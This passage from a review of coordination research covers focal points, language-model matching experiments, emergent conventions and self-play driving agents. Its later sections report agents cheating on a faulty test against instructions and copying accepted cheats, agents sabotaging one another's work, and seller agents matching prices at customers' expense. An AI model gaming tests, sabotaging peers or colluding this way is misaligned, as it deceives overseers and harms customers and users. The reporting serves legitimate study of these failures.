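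The two sites used different questions, so the experiment can't establish that the Dutch reason as a team and the English don't. Paris may be a more obvious favourite than anything on the Dutch list. The Dutch participants might have chosen Paris too if they had seen Calais and Paris.

### When fame gets in the way

Gneezy and Rottenstreich tested this more directly by varying how famous the options were while keeping one of them a different kind from the others. Business undergraduates in San Diego each shuffled a set of cards, so that the order could not serve as a clue, and earned $5 if they chose the same card as a partner. Every set contained two American presidents and one Chinese city.

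In a separate task, Gneezy and Rottenstreich asked one person which option was different from the others, then paid other participants if they and a partner both chose the option that person had named. This measured whether people could see the odd one out when told to look for it. The last column below shows the coordination index for people who were only told to match.

| Options | Chose the city to match | Chose the city when looking for the different one | Chance that two people matched |
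|---|---|---|---|
| **Buchanan, Pierce, Tianjin** | 64% | 87% | 47% |
| **Buchanan, Pierce, Shanghai** | 74% | 94% | 58% |
| **Lincoln, Washington, Shanghai** | 38% | 92% | 33% |
| **Lincoln, Washington, Tianjin** | 22% | 80% | 34% |

With obscure presidents, most people used the city to coordinate. With famous ones, they did no better than chance, because too few expected a partner to use the city, even though nearly everyone could identify it as different. When the task directed them to look for the different item, two people matched about 87% of the time on the set with Lincoln, Washington and Shanghai.

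A second experiment used photographs of three women and one man. Among people trying to match a partner's choice, 57% chose the man when none of the four was famous, compared with 35% when all four were celebrities. Gneezy and Rottenstreich conclude that fame leads people to ask which option a partner would favour, and that this question has no single answer when several options are equally famous.

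An agent can't predict what people will do by finding the rule that would be best for everyone to follow. Suppose it has to match one of these students on Lincoln, Washington or Tianjin. If it reasons that Tianjin is the only option a sensible pair could agree on, it will match 22% of the time. If it has seen earlier answers, it will choose Washington and match 40% of the time.

The students were paired only with other students from the same session, so these percentages may not hold elsewhere. They may also vary with the payoffs. Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2017), in *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games*, used games with three equilibria, two of them interchangeable, in which the third was always best for a pair reasoning as a team. Players were more likely to reason this way if the third equilibrium also divided the money more equally, and less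 likely if both would have earned more by matching on one of the others. In the previous section's game, with two indistinguishable prizes of 10 and a unique prize of 9, both players would earn more by matching on a 10, so many real players would probably choose a 10.

### Whether instinct carries over between games

Level-k reasoning would be much more useful to an agent if level-0 instincts stayed the same from one game to another, because researchers could then measure the instinct once and predict behaviour in any game with the same options. Hargreaves Heap, Rojo Arjona and Sugden (2014), in *How Portable Is Level-0 Behavior?*, tested this by using the same sets of labels in three games. Players won one game by matching and another by choosing differently. The third was hide and seek, in which the seeker wins by matching the hider's choice and the hider wins by avoiding the seeker's.

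If instinct depends only on how the options look, the level-0 favourite should be the same in the matching game and in hide and seek. In the matching game, level-1 players copy that favourite, and so does every level above, so the most common answer should reveal it. Researchers can then use that answer to predict behaviour in hide and seek, without deciding in advance which label stands out. A level-1 seeker should look at the favourite, and a level-1 hider should avoid it.

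The predictions failed. Other researchers had earlier reproduced the main patterns in hide and seek by fitting level-k models, but Hargreaves Heap and colleagues showed that this was weak support, because a model with adjustable instincts could have fitted most possible patterns.

A defender of level-k reasoning can reply that instinct should depend on the game, because people feel differently when they hide than when they seek. This is reasonable, but the theory then predicts much less, since researchers would have to measure instinct again for each new game. The designer of an AI agent has the same problem, because drivers' behaviour when merging is not a safe guide to their behaviour at a crossroads.

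### Unequal prizes

In nearly all these games, the players don't care which option they match on. Drivers at a junction do, because each would rather go first. Schelling tried a version of heads or tails with this conflict. If both players chose heads, A got $3 and B got $2, and if both chose tails, the prizes were reversed. Most players in both roles still chose heads (16 of 22 As and 15 of 22 Bs). Most Bs accepted the smaller prize because they expected A to choose heads, in which case choosing tails would have earned them nothing.

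The focal point was weaker when the prizes were unequal, though Schelling emphasised how well it held up. A randomly drawn A and B would have matched 58% of the time, compared with 75% when the prizes were equal. The samples were small, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, found that much smaller payoff differences could weaken focal points more. In one scenario, described in their web appendix, participants imagined playing with a University of Chicago student, and each had to choose one of two Chicago skyscrapers. A famous building worked well as a focal point when the payoffs were equal, but lost much of its effect when they were very slightly unequal.

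Crawford and colleagues also ran a paid game with the labels X and Y. When matching on either label paid both players $5, 76% chose X and random pairs matched 64% of the time. The researchers then added ten cents to one player's prize for matching on X and ten cents to the other's for matching on Y. Matching fell to 38%, below the 50% expected if both players had chosen by coin toss.

Players failed to match because most on both sides chose the option that paid the other person more, not because they were greedy. Among those who would earn more from Y, 78% chose X, compared with only 28% of those who would earn more from X. When the bonus was $5 instead of ten cents, most players chose the option that paid them more, and 47% of pairs matched.

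Level-k reasoning can explain the reversal. Suppose level-0 players lean slightly towards their own better prize and choose it 53% of the time. With a ten-cent bonus, a level-1 player expects 0.53 × $5 = $2.65 from choosing the partner's favourite and 0.47 × $5.10 = $2.40 from choosing their own, so they choose the partner's favourite. A level-1 partner reasons the same way, so each picks the other's favourite and they fail to match. With a $5 bonus, choosing their own favourite is worth 0.47 × $10 = $4.70, so each picks their own and they fail to match again. Explaining two opposite patterns with one small bias is some evidence for the theory, but the explanation came after the results, and the work by Hargreaves Heap and colleagues gives reason not to treat a good fit as proof.

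### Partners from different countries

Convention mismatch can arise when focal points vary between groups. Jackson and Xing (2014), in *Culture-dependent strategies in coordination games*, tested for such variation in online experiments with more than 1,000 participants, mostly from India and the United States. Their game had two equilibria that gave one player far more than the other, and a third that paid both players equally but slightly less in total. Participants in India were more likely than those in the United States to choose the strategies that led to unequal payoffs.

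A simpler, invented example shows how such a difference affects coordination. Suppose 80% of one group choose option A and 20% choose B, while another group does the reverse. Two people from the same group match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Two people from different groups match with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. Both groups have a coordination index of 0.68, so a researcher who compared only the indices would conclude that the groups behave alike.

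More generally, let *p* be the share of one group that chooses an option and *q* the share of the other. The average chance of matching within the groups exceeds the chance of matching across them by

½ Σ (*p* − *q*)²,

summed over the options. In the example this is ½ × (0.36 + 0.36) = 0.36. The formula also shows why weak habits do little harm. If the groups had split 60–40 and 40–60, the gap would have been only 0.04, although neither group would have coordinated much better than chance in the first place. Convention mismatch is worst between groups that are each very good at coordinating among themselves.

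People may be able to adjust if they know who they are dealing with. Sontuoso and Bhatia (2021), in *A Notion of Prominence for Games with Natural-Language Labels*, proposed that a word is prominent if people use it often, which researchers can estimate by counting it in large collections of text. Participants chose common words more often when they wanted to match and less often when they wanted to differ. Telling them which country the other players lived in changed how much they relied on word frequency. This is encouraging for agents, because word counts are available before any encounter. However, the method needs text from the right population, and people write very little about some habits, such as a driver waving others through.

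### From the questionnaire to the junction

One of Schelling's problems resembles the junction more than the others do, because the two players had to end up in different positions to win. One player had a sheet marked with an X and could erase the X. The other had a blank sheet and could write an X on it. They won only if exactly one sheet ended up with an X, in which case its holder got $3 and the other player got $2. Leaving both sheets alone is an obvious solution, much as letting the car on the right go first is. Eighteen of the 22 players with an X left it there, and 14 of the 19 with a blank sheet left it blank. If these players had been paired at random, they would have won about 65% of the time.

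That level of coordination is good for a questionnaire but would be dangerous on a road. If 74% of drivers accepted the less favourable role, as the players with blank sheets did, an agent with the junction payoffs from the first section would expect about −19 from going and −3.7 from yielding. Even heads, which 36 of Schelling's 42 respondents chose, falls just short of the 87% threshold for going. A focal point that is strong enough to win small prizes can therefore be too weak for driving, and a reliable right-of-way rule needs support from precedent and practice as well as salience.

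The experiments deliberately remove precedent. Most participants face each problem only once and never learn the result, whereas a driver has dealt with thousands of junctions. The participants' choices are therefore better evidence of how a convention might begin than of how well an established one works. A modest initial preference for one option could greatly affect later choices, as in Young's model.

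Participants also have time to think. San Diego students shuffled their cards for fifteen seconds before they saw the options, while a driver may have a second or two for the whole encounter. Reasoning about what would be best for both players is probably slower than choosing whatever comes to mind, so drivers might behave more like Mehta and colleagues' pickers than like the people who tried to match. None of these experiments put participants under that kind of time pressure.

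Most of the options were also words. Mehta and colleagues used a more spatial task in a companion paper, *Focal points in pure coordination games*, in which players had to assign circles on a grid to one of two squares. Players tended to assign each circle to the nearer square. Drivers also use distance as a cue, but the circles were fixed, while a driver can change what another driver expects by edging forward.

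## Experiments on language models that must match people or each other

Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they may be able to identify which options stand out to people. Aharon and colleagues tested this by giving more than 20 models the questions from Amsterdam and Nottingham, 14 from each city. Their main analysis covers seven *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run: three versions of Meta's Llama, two of Alibaba's Qwen and two sizes of OpenAI's GPT-oss. The researchers asked each question 90 times, 30 times in each of three random orders of the options.

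The models got the same three instructions as people (pick, guess or coordinate), but the last two described the partner as another language model. Nearly all the scores therefore measure how well models match other models rather than people.

### Matching without trying

The scores below are normalised coordination indices, averaged over the questions. Choosing at random gives 1.

| | People | Llama models | Qwen models |
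|---|---|---|---|
| **Amsterdam, pick** | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| **Amsterdam, guess** | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
| **Amsterdam, coordinate** | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| **Nottingham, pick** | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| **Nottingham, guess** | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
| **Nottingham, coordinate** | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

People matched much more often when they were trying to than when they were only picking. The models matched nearly as often when only picking, which suggests that they score well mainly because their answers vary little. Models from the same family give especially similar answers. When Aharon and colleagues pooled all seven models, the group did about as well as people in Amsterdam but clearly worse than people in Nottingham, both at guessing and at coordinating.

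The order of the options may explain part of the models' success. Many models chose whichever option came first, and some responses gave the reason that another model would probably do the same. A model that always chose the first of five options would match all the comparison runs that used the same order, which is about a third of them, and a fifth of the rest by chance. Its match rate would be about 47%, or a normalised index of 2.3, which is higher than people scored at either site. This strategy may not work with a real partner, who might see the options in a different order or not as a list at all.

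### Where the models fell behind

One Nottingham question offered champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing as a prize. People trying to match overwhelmingly chose money, and two of them picked at random would have matched about 87% of the time. The models most often chose chocolate and matched about 54% of the time. They matched slightly more often when they were choosing without trying to match.

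Another question listed five times of the week. People settled on Saturday night, while the models split between two answers. A third question listed Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. People chose Florida, and the models mostly chose the first item. When the options were 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people tended to guess 2000, but many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number, which few people would notice and even fewer would expect a stranger to notice.

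Aharon and colleagues also had a language model sort the answers by whether they stood out as the only option with some property, the only one without it, central, or extreme. In Nottingham, people's choices covered most of these categories, while the larger GPT-oss model's choices clustered on central options. This bias towards the centre helps explain the weak Nottingham results, though the finding depends on how the sorting model classified the answers.

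The GPT-oss models can reason at low, medium or high effort, but more reasoning did not help and sometimes lowered their scores. The larger model often wrote an elaborate argument and then chose the first option in a randomly ordered list. We would expect this from Gilbert's objection to focal points, since the partner faces the same problem.

### Three prompts

Aharon and colleagues tested three kinds of advice in the prompt. In the "saliency" prompt, they recommended choosing an option entirely different from the others. In the "all-features" prompt, they explained the four ways an option can stand out and gave an order of preference. In the "culture" prompt, they told the model that it and its human partner were both from Nottingham, or both from Amsterdam, and asked it to choose what people from there would like.

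Only the culture prompt clearly helped at both sites. On the Nottingham coordination questions, it raised the Llama score from 2.50 to 2.66 and the Qwen score from 2.14 to 2.31, and it raised the pooled group's score above people's. The saliency prompt lowered the scores to 2.29 for Llama and 1.69 for Qwen, and the all-features prompt lowered them to 2.05 and 1.77.

This is probably because the culture prompt gave every model the same definite population to think about. With that prompt, models chose Saturday night almost every time and matched about 95% of the time. Advice to look for something different is less definite, because several options can each be different in some way. But the culture prompt also replaced the model partner with a human one and asked about preferences, so we can't tell from this experiment which change mattered most.

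It didn't always work. It didn't improve the models' answers to the question about Florida. On the question about years, the larger GPT-oss model at high effort often chose 1978 because Nottingham Forest won the football league that year.

The saliency prompt did raise the models' index on the Florida question to 2.86, almost the same as people's 2.88. But models given this prompt nearly always chose Ontario, the only option outside the United States, while people had matched on Florida, so the prompt would not help a model match a human partner.

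### Do the models match people?

In the only part of the matching experiment that addresses this directly, Aharon and colleagues mixed people's answers with answers from the larger GPT-oss model and calculated the index for the mixture. On the Nottingham coordination questions, with no advice in the prompt, the index fell from about 2.18 to 1.31.

We can work out from this how well the model matched people. If half the answers come from people and half from the model, a random pair contains two people a quarter of the time, two model answers a quarter of the time, and one of each half the time. So

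mixed index = ¼ (people with people) + ¼ (model with model) + ½ (people with model).

The index for the model with itself can't be below 1, the level of random choice. The index for people with the model is therefore at most 2 × 1.31 − ½ × (2.18 + 1), or about 1.03. So the model matched people at best about as often as chance, and probably less often, since it surely matched itself more often than chance. The same calculation for Amsterdam gives an upper limit of about 1.2.

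The instructions in these runs mentioned another model, so the model was not being asked to match people. With the culture prompt, which did mention a person, the Nottingham index fell by only 0.49, which raises the upper limit to about 1.8. But if the model matched itself as well as the Llama models matched themselves, its index with people would still be about 1. The mixture may have improved mostly because the model agreed more with itself.

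### Dividing discs on a board

The evidence about people is more encouraging in the Bargaining Table, a game in which the players' interests partly conflict. Each player has a square on a 9 × 9 board that also holds several numbered discs. Without communicating, each player assigns every disc to one of the two players. If they agree on a disc, the chosen player gets its value, and if they disagree, each loses 20% of that value.

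The first game has five discs worth 12 points in total. If each disc goes to the nearer player, both players get 6 points. If one player follows that rule and the other claims every disc, the first loses 1.2 points and the second gains 4.8. If both claim every disc, each loses 2.4. Any complete agreement is an equilibrium, even one that gives every disc to the same player, so this game has 32 such equilibria. Distance is an obvious way to choose one, as it was for the players who assigned circles to squares for Mehta and colleagues.

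In 2020, Dor Mizrahi and colleagues recorded the choices of 93 students in ten games with discs worth 104 points in total. Aharon and colleagues combined those choices with those of the two GPT-oss models. The table gives the person's average total.

| Instruction added to the model's prompt | Person's points with the smaller model | Person's points with the larger model |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 18.8 | 32.0 |
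| **Maximise the joint payoff** | 18.1 | 32.9 |
| **Maximise your own payoff** | 15.0 | 31.5 |
| **Use the four ways of standing out** | 9.6 | 30.2 |
| **Anticipate the other player and prefer discs they are unlikely to take** | 26.4 | 33.3 |

People in the same seat earned 27.6 with another person as their partner and 33.9 with a simple program that assigned each disc to the nearer player. So the larger model was a better partner than a typical student, but no better than the simple program. Higher reasoning effort again brought no clear benefit.

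Comparing only the models' own scores would have missed how badly the smaller one treated its partners. With no added instruction, both models earned about 28.5 points for themselves, but people earned 13 points less with the smaller model than with the larger one.

No student played against a model. The students had made their choices with other partners in mind, so they couldn't adapt to the model or react to learning that their partner was a machine.

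Aharon and colleagues also tested whether a model could predict where people end up when nobody is trying to match. For 65 real cases, the model marked on a map where it expected searchers to find a missing hiker. Prompts about how people move and which places stand out reduced the average error by at most 11 metres. When the hiker was near a landmark such as a trail junction, the best prompt cut the error from about 2,580 metres to 2,410, but searchers wouldn't know in advance which cases those were.

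### How models form a convention

In all these tasks the models meet a problem once and never learn the result. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, later published in *Science Advances*, gave them repeated encounters instead. They used the *naming game*, a standard model of how a group comes to share a word:

1. The experimenters draw two agents at random from a group, usually of 24.
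2. Each agent sees the rules, a list of ten letters in its own random order, and a record of its last five encounters. The record gives both players' choices and the agent's score.
3. Each agent chooses a letter without seeing the other's choice.
4. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't.
5. Each agent adds the result to its record, and the experimenters draw another pair.

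The agents are not told that they belong to a group. Each tries only to match its current partner, and at first it usually fails. Even so, groups settled on one letter with all four models that Flint Ashery and colleagues tested. Three models reached consensus by round 15, while the oldest, Llama 2, took longer. Groups of 200 took about as many rounds as groups of 24. A convention also emerged when the agents could choose from all 26 letters.

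This is close to the process in Young's theory, with each agent's short memory serving as its sample of past play. An agent joining an established group would still have to learn which convention the group follows, as it would in a group of people.

### A bias that no single agent has

All the letters earn the same reward, so each should become the convention equally often. But some did so far more often than others, and the favourites differed between models. Individual agents' preferences can explain some cases. With the whole alphabet available, agents mostly started with A, and A became the convention. But a group could also favour a letter when its members had no initial preference.

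Flint Ashery and colleagues traced how this happens in a game where Llama 3.1 agents chose between two letters, Q and M. In the first encounter, agents chose M 50.8% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. In the second, they nearly always repeated a letter that had worked and switched from one that had failed, so the group remained evenly split.

A bias appeared in the third encounter, among agents that had failed twice. Those whose last partner had played M chose M 85% of the time, but those with the same history with M and Q swapped chose Q only 45% of the time. Over all histories, the share choosing M rose to 56%. Agents then met M more often, which reinforced the bias. A safety test of a single agent with an empty memory would not have detected it.

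Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, studied eleven pairs of words. They measured four models' response probabilities for each possible memory, then used them to simulate much larger groups. Interaction could strengthen or reverse a preference that individual agents already had, or create one where they had none. As groups grew, the outcome became more predictable, until the same word won every time. This took between two and about 10,000 agents, depending on the model and the words.

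When choosing between the words "her" and "his", groups of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her", while groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents settled on "his". Individual agents of all four models had started with nearly the same preferences. Two companies could therefore test individual agents, find similar preferences, and still deploy groups that follow opposite conventions. Every group contained only one model, so the study doesn't show what would happen if the groups met.

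### Overturning a convention

Flint Ashery and colleagues next added agents that always used the losing letter. If there were enough of these committed agents, the rest of the group switched. The share needed ranged from 2% with Llama 3 (one agent in a group of 48) to 67% with Llama 2. In comparable experiments on people, the threshold was about 25%.

A small minority of committed agents could overturn a letter that the group only weakly favoured, but overturning a strongly favoured letter took a much larger minority. In one model, groups that started on the less favoured letter abandoned it without any committed agents.

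Later work also finds no single tipping point for agents. *Indirect tipping* (2026) reports that the share of agents needed to flip a group depends on the model, the size of the group, and which convention is challenging which. In small groups this share can also vary from run to run, so *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) measures it as the smallest share that flips a group in at least half of 200 runs. Larger groups don't seem less likely to follow a majority. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), the pull of the majority stayed level or grew slightly as group size rose from 20 to 500 agents.

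### Whether the models remember the game

The naming game is well known, so the models' training data probably includes descriptions of it. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the agents may simply be reproducing published results. They showed the game's rules to 14 models and asked whether the rules resembled any known theory. Most models identified a coordination game and answered that a player should repeat a successful choice. Many also predicted that play would converge. Barrie and Törnberg add that the simulation's code makes agents keep a word after a match, which makes consensus more likely.

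Flint Ashery and colleagues point out in their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that, from each model's perspective, the game appeared to be against a single partner. Sticking with the first successful word is ideal for a pair but can prevent consensus in a group, because different pairs succeed with different words. There is also nothing in the literature that would lead a model to prefer M to Q, or to drop an established word when a few agents keep using another.

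The reply is convincing about which convention wins and how groups change it, but less so about whether agents would form a convention at all in a situation unlike any in their training text. A model could have learned from that text to repeat a choice that works and to copy the other agent's choice when the two don't match, and those two habits do much to produce consensus.

Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, found a simpler shortcut in naming games with open-weight models. Agents at first seemed to reach conventions with hardly any negotiation, but they had all seen the ten names in the same order and shared a preference among them. When Bin Tareaf gave each agent its own order, seven of eight models still formed conventions but took 1.5 to 2.5 times as long, and the eighth no longer did so reliably. This objection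 applies to any test in which all the agents see the names in the same order. It doesn't affect the result of Flint Ashery and colleagues, who had already shuffled the list for every agent.

### When agents need to differ

Some situations require agents to act differently from each other, as when two drivers meet at a junction and one has to go while the other waits. Agents that think alike are at a disadvantage in these situations. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a report by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, contains several examples. In one, 30 agents started building a game at the same moment, and 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) named "mvp-game-loop". Counting only that name, two randomly chosen agents would have matched 35% of the time. That would be a good result for people trying to match, given how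 many names were possible, but these agents would have been better off with different names.

In another experiment, agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, each tried to get in first by sending requests up to 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. Similarity also helped agents coordinate at customers' expense. Competing sellers matched prices to the penny, though they could see only one another's public prices.

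Agents can coordinate on different actions if something distinguishes them, as when the driver on the left yields to the driver on the right. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested this with groups of nine agents that could complete up to eight jobs if they spread out their requests. Groups running OpenAI's Sol model completed an average of 6.0 jobs with no number in the prompt, 5.1 when all nine agents saw the same number, and 7.3 when each agent saw a different number.

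About three-quarters of Sol's requests went to the favourite option whether the numbers were the same or different. Different numbers helped because they spread the other quarter more evenly across the groups. Google's Gemini improved in much the same way, but Anthropic's Haiku chose the favourite every time, whatever number it saw, so different numbers didn't help it.

### One agent for each user

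Agents that work for different people may also have conflicting goals. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games and found coordination rates between 62% and 85%. In games where an agent gained by betraying its partner, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%. A good score on matching tasks is therefore a poor predictor of how a model behaves when interests conflict.

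*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared giving each user their own agent with having a single coordinator serve everyone. In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. The table gives the value of the completed work as a share of the best possible result.

| | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| **One coordinator** | 64% | 32% |
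| **One agent each, able to send messages** | 30% | 12% |
| **One agent each, no messages** | 7% | 2% |

Many agents never acted. With Sonnet 5, the share that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Missing information explains part of the gap between the teams and the coordinator, since the coordinator sees every request at once and a team member starts with only its own. But in a simulated clinic, Opus 5 agents often had every fact they needed and still failed to book an urgent patient.

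A shared rule could close the gap. In a third setting, four agents had to get software changes tested and merged before a deadline, but there wasn't time for every change. Opus 5 teams achieved 81% of the best possible value, while a coordinator achieved 92%. When Paliskara and colleagues told every agent the order of priority and had a team leader announce which change to drop, the teams reached 97%. Opus 5 agents that knew the order did about as well without a leader, but the agents rarely came up with such a rule themselves.

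Rules depend on messages arriving in time. When groups placed a shared food order or booking, one user made a special request. Someone nearly always sent it to the agent that completed the purchase, but that agent received it before paying in only about half to two-thirds of cases. Of Opus 5's failed cases, 73% succeeded when the researchers blocked payment until the agent had read its messages, compared with 46% when they simply ran the cases again.

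Agents with incompatible instructions can start to work against each other. Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, without telling any of them about the others. The agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and sabotaged one another's work. The conflict ended in a truce in 98% of runs with one Claude model, Mythos 5, but in most runs with two older models it ended by force or didn't end.

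### Copying a cheat

An agent can also learn local practices from its teammates. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments in which agents solved programming problems with one faulty test that correct code always failed. An agent could honestly submit correct code anyway or report the fault, or it could cheat, against its instructions, by writing code to produce the wrong answer that the test expected.

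An agent that copies a cheat doesn't need to match its teammates, because the code passes the test whether or not they cheat, so this is not a coordination game. Copying a cheat resembles Millikan's example of opening a jar with hot water, a method that spreads because it works. The experiments are still useful here because they show how strongly agents respond to what others do.

In Vaid's main model, GPT-5.6 Luna, 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams with a shared record of past work, 94% cheated if the record contained a cheat that the system had accepted, compared with 4% if it contained only honest work.

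Agents may have copied the cheat because it gave them a method, or because its acceptance suggested that cheating was allowed. Vaid separated these explanations by keeping the code the same and changing the label. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when a line in the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance. Apparent permission therefore increased copying, but the example itself also had an effect. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected nearly all the cheats, 34% of the agents that saw one went on to cheat.

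The timing of a warning also mattered. When an honest agent posted a warning about a cheat that had no label, only 20% of agents cheated, but 82% cheated when the same warning came after the system had accepted the cheat. In Bicchieri's terms, agents seem to take the record as evidence both of what others do and of what the group approves of, and this evidence can outweigh a written rule. An agent that learned to drive from a record of Pittsburgh junctions might pick up the illegal left turn in the same way.

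Some models were more suggestible than others. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Most of the other experiments used one model and one kind of task, and Vaid usually planted the first cheat, so the percentages may not apply to agents in ordinary use.

The habit also carried over poorly to fresh agents. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Unlike an American driver, who carries the habit of keeping right to Britain, these agents mostly lost the habit without the text in which they had seen it.

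## Simulated agents and the conventions they learn in training

A language model can pick up a habit from the text of one conversation and lose it in the next. In *reinforcement learning*, an agent tries many actions and comes to repeat the ones that earn reward. This training changes the network itself, so the agent carries its habits into every later encounter. Trial and error is far too slow and dangerous on real roads, so researchers usually train driving agents in simulation, where something has to control the other cars. The simplest option is *self-play*, in which the agent practises with copies of itself.

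Self-play works very well for Go and chess. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, if self-play settles down, it has reached an equilibrium, and each side's strategy is then safe against any opponent. For example, a rock-paper-scissors player that picks each option with equal probability breaks even on average against everybody, even if it has only practised against itself.

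In a coordination game such as choosing a side of the road, copies of an agent do well together whether they all keep left or all keep right. Self-play can end in either equilibrium, and the resulting agent does well only with partners that ended in the same one. Researchers therefore also use *cross-play*, which pairs agents from separate training runs. The aim is *zero-shot coordination*, which means succeeding with a new partner without practising together first.

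### Two sides of a simulated road

Lerer and Peysakhovich trained ten agents to navigate a grid. Each agent saw the direction of its goal and any other agents nearby. It earned 1 for reaching the goal, lost 5 for hitting another agent and 0.1 for hitting a wall. The rewards didn't depend on which side of the road an agent kept to, but over 20 training runs, some groups learned to keep left and others to keep right. An agent earned high rewards with its training partners and much lower rewards with nine agents from a run that had learned the opposite convention.

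A developer who looked only at training scores would not see how much worse agents do with partners from other training runs than with copies of themselves. The difference can be very large when many conventions are equally good. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a game in which four agents start together in the middle of a grid and have to reach four different destinations, which they can divide in 24 ways. Agents from ordinary self-play scored 990 with copies of themselves and 77 with agents from other runs.

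### Choosing an equilibrium with a few observations

Suppose an agent is about to join a group that already has a convention, and its designer has a short record of what members of the group did in particular situations. In *observationally augmented self-play*, Lerer and Peysakhovich train the agent to maximise

reward in self-play + λ Σ log π(*a* | *s*).

The sum runs over the record. π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the agent would take the recorded action *a* in situation *s*, and λ sets how much the record counts. The logarithm is 0 when this probability is 1, −0.7 when it is 0.5, and −4.6 when it is 0.01. A policy that keeps left therefore scores badly on a record of people keeping right, even if it does well with copies of itself.

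In the traffic game, 20 observations, two from each of the ten drivers, were enough for the new agent to learn which side of the road the group drove on and earn nearly as much as agents that had trained together. An agent that only imitated the same 20 observations drove badly.

An imitator has to learn everything from the record, including how to reach a goal and steer round walls in situations the record doesn't cover. An agent in self-play learns all that from the reward and needs the record only to find out which equilibrium the others are in, which is a single yes-or-no question when there are two possible conventions. The method assumes that the group is in an equilibrium. If half the drivers kept left and half kept right, a few observations could lead the agent to settle on one side and leave it unprepared for drivers on the other.

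In the second experiment, a speaker knew which of three landmarks was the goal and could send one of 20 symbols to a listener, who had to go there. With a different symbol for each landmark, there are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 possible codes. One observation of the speaker naming a landmark leaves 342 of them, a second leaves 18, and a third identifies the code. A new speaker only had to learn the code, so it could manage by imitation alone. A new listener also had to learn how to move, and imitation failed badly even with hundreds of observations, whereas self-play with fairly few observations worked.

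The third experiment was a stag hunt on a grid. A plant was worth 1 to whoever reached it, and a stag was worth 5 to each agent if both stepped on it at once, but nothing to an agent that arrived alone. Ordinary self-play never led to joint hunting. Early in training, agents are too unskilled to hunt together, so going after the stag earns nothing and both learn to gather plants. Lerer and Peysakhovich produced some hunters by changing the rewards, then gave recordings of their behaviour to new agents training under the original rewards. With a moderate number of observations, the new agents often learned the convention of hunting together, and they earned more than pairs from ordinary self-play.

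Too much weight on the record can create equilibria that don't exist in the real game. For example, if five agents each choose A or B and earn a point for every other agent that makes the same choice, they are in equilibrium only when all five agree. But if training on the record holds one agent to A, the other four can settle on B and stay there. Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest shrinking the weight, λ, towards zero during training, although keeping it constant caused no trouble in their experiments.

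Even a short record can be hard to collect because it must include both the situation and the action, and an observer can't tell what a driver saw in the mirror. *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions* (Tucker, Zhou and Shah, 2020) adds a second record that lists only actions. A separate network learns to distinguish the agent's actions from the recorded ones, and the agent learns to make them harder to distinguish, which moves its overall mix of actions towards the group's. With four equally common situations and two possible actions, there are 16 policies. If the group takes each action half the time, only 6 policies match that mix, and if it always takes the same action, only 1 does. With the list of actions, agents came closer to the group's convention from as few as two full observations. The list has to be representative, though, or the agent will learn the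 wrong mix.

### Driving simulators and human data

Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, tried a similar approach on recorded traffic. They used the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large collection of nine-second scenes from real roads, and proceeded in three steps:

1. They trained a network to imitate 30 minutes of driving from 200 scenes.
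2. They froze this network as a reference.
3. They trained new agents by self-play, with a reward for reaching a destination and a small penalty for departing from the reference.

The penalty is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the reference gives action *a* the probability τ(*a*) and the agent gives it π(*a*), the penalty is

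Σ τ(*a*) log [τ(*a*) / π(*a*)],

summed over the possible actions. Say the reference yields 90% of the time at some junction. An agent that also yields 90% of the time pays nothing, one that yields half the time pays 0.37, and one that yields 10% of the time pays 1.76. Cornelisse and Vinitsky gave this penalty a weight of only 0.06, so an agent could still depart from the reference where that earned enough reward. It needed to, because the reference was a poor driver.

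They then put one agent at a time into 10,000 new scenes in which every other vehicle repeated its recorded movements.

| | Reached its destination | Hit another vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| **Imitation only** | 44% | 14.4% |
| **Self-play only** | 67% | 27.3% |
| **Self-play with the penalty** | 76% | 14.7% |

When the self-play agents controlled every vehicle in the new scenes, only 8.9% of them hit another vehicle. That rate tripled when recorded drivers replaced the other copies of the agent. The penalty roughly halved collisions with recorded drivers. This only matched the collision rate of plain imitation, but far more agents reached their destinations than with imitation.

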